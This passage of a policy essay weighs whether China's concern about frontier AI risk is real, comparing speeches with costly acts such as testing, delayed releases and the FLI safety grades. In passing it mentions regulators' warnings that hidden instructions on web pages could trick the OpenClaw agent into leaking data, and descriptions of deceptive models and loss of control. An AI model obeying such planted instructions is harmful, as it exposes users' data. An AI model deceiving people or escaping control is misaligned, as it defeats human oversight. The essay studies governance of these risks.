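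Lu attributes the change to Chinese models catching up. When they were far behind, officials could regard the dangers of the most powerful models as distant and regulate only how companies used AI. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Chinese leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns, especially in countries where Chinese companies want customers. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The timing fits her explanation, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the eve of the speech. But many of the dangers became easier to see in the same period, so a government with no interest in exports might have changed its language too.

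Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more tests of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) goes further, interpreting the message as ranking stability "ahead of any near-term gains". But Xi discussed growth before safety, and at greater length, and he didn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

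Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance, puts less weight on safety and sees openness as the main theme of the speech. She thinks Beijing believes it can gain more by spreading AI widely than by holding a lead of a few months. The export licences that Beijing proposed in October fit this view less well, although the draft would still let companies publish their models.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, says countries with no frontier AI company may welcome Xi's promise to protect the "uniqueness of cultures", but she doubts Beijing would apply it when its own politics are at stake. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on Chinese models.

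### Speeches to foreign guests as evidence

All these readings are open to the objection that a speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of domestic policy. Xi was launching an international organisation and had good reason to sound responsible, and the speech did not require regulators to do anything. In *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke raised a similar doubt about the 2025 conference. After hearing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warn there that AI might become impossible to control, Thorbecke asked whether anybody was listening, since both China and the United States wanted to go faster.

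Statements to the conference have left out important matters before. Loke recalls that in 2018, within weeks of American sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies. Reports of his letter to the conference that September do not mention this, though it was one of his main concerns about technology that year.

On 8 July 2026, nine days before the conference, Xi gave a similar warning, this time to a Chinese audience. He told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Trivium describes his tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong", though the rest of the speech was mostly upbeat.

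It is also unclear whether foreign governments wanted to hear about loss of control. Graylin reports that in submissions to the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva earlier that month, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity-building. If Xi had only wanted to please the governments attending, offering training places and weather warnings would probably have been enough.

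Many of the listeners were Chinese. The conference sold about 200,000 tickets, according to the Sinica Podcast, and Xinhua published the full speech in Chinese, including the word *shikong*. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who attended, writes that officials use careful language on the conference stage to give guidance, which companies interpret and may benefit from following.

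Xi therefore probably meant his warning for Chinese officials and companies as well, but it is much less clear what he wanted them to do. An official told to "refine measures" against loss of control could order a compulsory test, fund research or simply mention the risk in a speech. Xi was far more specific about aid, and developing countries will be able to check in 2031 whether they received the training places he promised.

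## Whether conduct has followed the words

Xi, the ministries and TC260 have all described AI escaping human control as a danger. Observers who have read much the same statements disagree about the motives for them. The best way to choose between their explanations is to look at what Chinese regulators and companies have done about the danger, and what they gave up to do it.

### Three readings of the record

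The most hopeful reading is that Beijing's concern is real and that other governments could reach an agreement with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this case in a July 2026 memo of statements that MIRI says show a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Its 12 entries include Xi's speech that month, the Bletchley Declaration and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

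If MIRI's reading is right, Beijing can be expected to accept a fair mutual limit when offered one, and might propose one itself. Refusing fair terms would be strong evidence against that reading. Beijing's hostility to Dario Amodei's plan is much weaker evidence, because the plan came with chip controls.

A second reading is that safety language mainly serves diplomacy and influence. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes a growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese views on safety are converging with their own, arguing that the two sides mean fundamentally different things by safe AI. Beijing does gain from sounding responsible, since it wants members for WAICO and foreign customers for Chinese models. If this reading is right, we would expect officials to talk about frontier risk mostly to foreigners and change little at home.

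Some evidence suggests that China's AI safety policies are meant for domestic use. TC260 released version 2.0 of its Framework during a domestic cybersecurity week in September 2025, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Within ten days, it was recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the document was mainly for Chinese officials and companies, despite its official English translation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) adds that the national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. That listing has no obvious diplomatic purpose.

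Sheehan (2024) gives the third reading in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. He saw growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared the worry about catastrophic risks, but thought China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. He also pointed out that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on China and kept it from being excluded from international discussions.

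One of his examples was a 2021 paper in which Gao Wen and co-authors warned that, without countermeasures, the default result of an AI system improving itself "will inevitably be catastrophic". But in December 2026, Gao told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". He may well believe both, and his exception for systems that rewrite their own goals seems to carry over from the earlier paper.

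On Sheehan's reading, Chinese safety work should grow as the models improve, as long as it does not slow China's effort to catch up. If China alone adopted a limit that slowed its AI development, that would count against this reading, and so would a complete lack of safety work. Almost anything in between would fit, so this is the hardest of the three readings to disprove but also the least informative. More specifically, Sheehan suggested watching whether China would create or strengthen institutions for frontier safety and whether it would build their tests into regulation. CnAISDA, launched six months later, partly meets the first condition, but the second was still unmet in late 2026.

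*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) takes the argument further. Sheehan expects each government to act on safety out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and calls this "AI safety in parallel". He also warns that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials offer to do more on safety only in return for looser chip controls. Beijing has complained about the controls in the talks but has not publicly made that offer.

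### What a list of quotations leaves out

As its title suggests, MIRI's memo *Promising Signals* collects encouraging statements rather than refusals. But several of its quotations come from speeches that also contain less encouraging passages. The memo quotes Ambassador Zhang Jun's 2023 call for people to be able to press a stop button, but not his attack in the same speech on "exclusive small clubs". It quotes Xi on human control but omits his complaint about overstretching national security. It also cites the New Generation AI Development Plan as evidence that China has been willing to engage since 2017, though in that plan the State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

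The last entry in the memo is an April 2025 article by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who wanted the two countries to build trust and address existential risks together. In September 2026 the *Global Times* quoted her as saying that cheap Chinese models were threatening Anthropic's business. Both remarks are genuine, and a reader who saw only one would misunderstand her views.

Refusals are just as easy to find. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who reject a moratorium are both trying to contain China, which would imply that no American position on the subject is sincere.

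Both lists could come from the same four days, 13 to 16 September 2026. In that time the *Global Times* denounced the slowdown, the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and Qi's article came out, but TC260 also published its description of deceptive models, and the ministry called for safeguards against AI getting out of control. A list of refusals would also leave out China's rules on registration and testing, which Sheehan calls the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world. A fairer method is to choose the kind of act first and then record every example, including the disappointing ones.

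### Why costly acts are better evidence

A statement is poor evidence of concern if a government would make it whether or not it was worried. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worried government would sign something like the Bletchley Declaration 95% of the time and an unworried one 90% of the time. For an observer who thought the two equally likely, a signature should raise the chance that the government is worried from 50% to only about 51%. But if a worried government would delay a leading model 30% of the time and an unworried one 5% of the time, a delay should raise that chance from 50% to about 86%. The lack of a delay should lower it only to about 42%, because most worried governments would not have ordered one either.

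An act counts as a sacrifice if it delayed a product, bound a company, spent money or gave up an advantage. Motives still matter, because companies make sacrifices for many reasons. Alibaba gave up some foreign users when it withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, but its reasons may have been commercial.

### Promises and published frameworks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies (16 by the Carnegie Endowment's count), including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed voluntary, non-binding safety commitments arranged by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, partly through red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Five new companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which added a request for more assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", according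 to Zhang and colleagues.

In May 2024, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Such a framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai had still not published one by mid-2026, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek.

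METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind, and the others are from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies outside China had also kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights.

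The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the best Chinese framework in July 2025. It says that a model approaching a "yellow line" needs extra safeguards and oversight. A model that crosses a "red line", for instance by making dangerous biological agents easier to obtain, may face restrictions on its release or further development, which would sometimes amount to a limit on the pace of development. But the laboratory wrote the framework as an example for other developers, and they don't have to follow it.

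The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave the Chinese companies low grades in its index. Seven reviewers looked at evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
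|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F (0.47) |

The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. Much of the gap comes from three American companies, since xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which Chinese rules cover most thoroughly. All three failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities.

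The grades partly reflect what companies disclose, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not return the institute's survey. The institute also published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it has firm views on what a responsible company should do. However, its review panel included Zeng Yi, who has inside knowledge of Chinese AI.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) shows a similar gap. It found safety frameworks for 15 of 30 agents, but for only one of the five from developers incorporated in China. Five is a small sample, and some Chinese developers may follow a framework without publishing it.

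### Testing and delay before release

Chinese companies already run tests before release, and a national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk for those tests, in areas such as forbidden content, discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add compulsory tests for catastrophic risks.

The lack of such tests suggests that Beijing is less worried about the dangers they would measure, because it can clearly delay a product when it cares enough about the danger, as it did with chatbots in 2023. It has used that power over political answers but not over help with biological weapons. Sheehan and Singer partly excuse this on the grounds that methods for measuring dangerous abilities are still immature everywhere.

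Outside testing is also rarer in China. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with independent evaluators and government institutes, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports no known case of a third party testing a Chinese system before release. The analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, notes that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. American federal regulators lack this general power. But no Chinese rule requires companies to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do.

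DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. This secrecy slightly strengthens the case that its concern is real, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would have published something. But without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were any good or led DeepSeek to change anything.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published findings on 15 coding models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It rated two as high risk, partly by measuring how often an amateur could get complete attack code out of them. Most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the academy invited companies to register for its 2026 tests, which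 means that a company expecting a bad result can stay away.

The clearest sacrifice by a Chinese developer came in August 2026, when Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners could use it in the meantime. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

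Z.ai delayed a product and briefly gave up an advantage. But it had deliberately trained the model to get better at finding such flaws, and the announcement was also good publicity. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public, so the delay gave defenders little more than a short head start. Z.ai held back a finished model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training itself, which affected how fast capabilities grew.

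American companies have retreated as well. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now say that whether they pause will depend on what competitors do, which is close to Beijing's position.

Chinese regulators have held back less than the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. Washington, by contrast, briefly restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of their hacking abilities. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that Beijing was considering similar controls a month later, and these became the draft export rules of October.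 Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may also sort open models into tiers, with different rules for each. Stricter rules for the top tier would be much better evidence of concern than another speech, because Beijing would be giving up some of the influence that open models have won abroad.

### Incidents, penalties and money

TC260's nonbinding emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. American companies face firmer duties under state law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar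 law with a 72-hour deadline. Some of the American lead in published frameworks therefore comes from legal pressure, as does Chinese companies' work on content.

No Chinese regulator appears to have punished a company for neglecting frontier risk. The known penalties, such as those in Shanghai in June 2025, concern other harms. When OpenClaw, an AI agent with a lobster as its emblem, became popular in early 2026, the authorities responded with advice. China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that mentions of the manual drew more than a million views on one social network.

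The government was firmer about companion chatbots, banning AI partners for minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers both the ban and a report proposing eight new security standards for AI agents, six of them to be written within one or two years. The government made a binding rule on children's attachment to chatbots first, probably because parents were already complaining and the rule barely affects frontier research.

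Spending is the hardest of the four kinds of cost to check, because Chinese companies do not publish what they spend on frontier safety. In 2024 Sheehan found that most Chinese technical work on the subject came from universities and relatively little from the leading companies, unlike in the United States. ByteDance had set up a safety department by October 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, but much of the department's work may be on content and fraud rather than frontier safety.

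Concordia AI funds some of the checking itself. Its monitoring platform, described in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covers 15 leading developers worldwide and tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold. The platform covers American models as well as Chinese ones, so these trends do not reflect Chinese models alone.

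### How the readings fare

The acts that required some sacrifice are few and small, and most came from companies. This is a problem for MIRI's reading, though it is a slightly unfair test of it. A country in a race may sincerely want both sides to slow down and still refuse to go first, as American companies now do. Domestic conduct shows how far Beijing will go alone, and it might go further under an agreement.

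The timing of Beijing's complaints gives MIRI some support. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese media covered the American calls for slower development in June and July 2026, but the government made no official statement about them. It responded only in September, after Amodei had proposed a slowdown together with measures against the Chinese Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang think the Party will always respond to the attack in such a text rather than to the proposed slowdown. They also found that some influential people in Chinese AI policy were increasingly interested in slowing frontier development as one possible response to its risks, although the wider community remained sceptical. The government's silence in June is weak evidence that it was open to a slowdown, since officials may have thought the idea was unlikely to be adopted.

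The diplomatic reading explains why Beijing's promises abroad have required it to give up so little, but it does not explain the emergency plans and technical standards written for Chinese officials, or a Chinese company's decision to hold back its own model.

Sheehan's reading fits best. Chinese safety work has grown mainly where it demands little, in guidance and voluntary tests, and it stops short of anything that would put Chinese developers further behind. He and Singer wrote in October 2025 that China still gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Over the following year, China's rhetoric shifted toward addressing risk more than its practice did.
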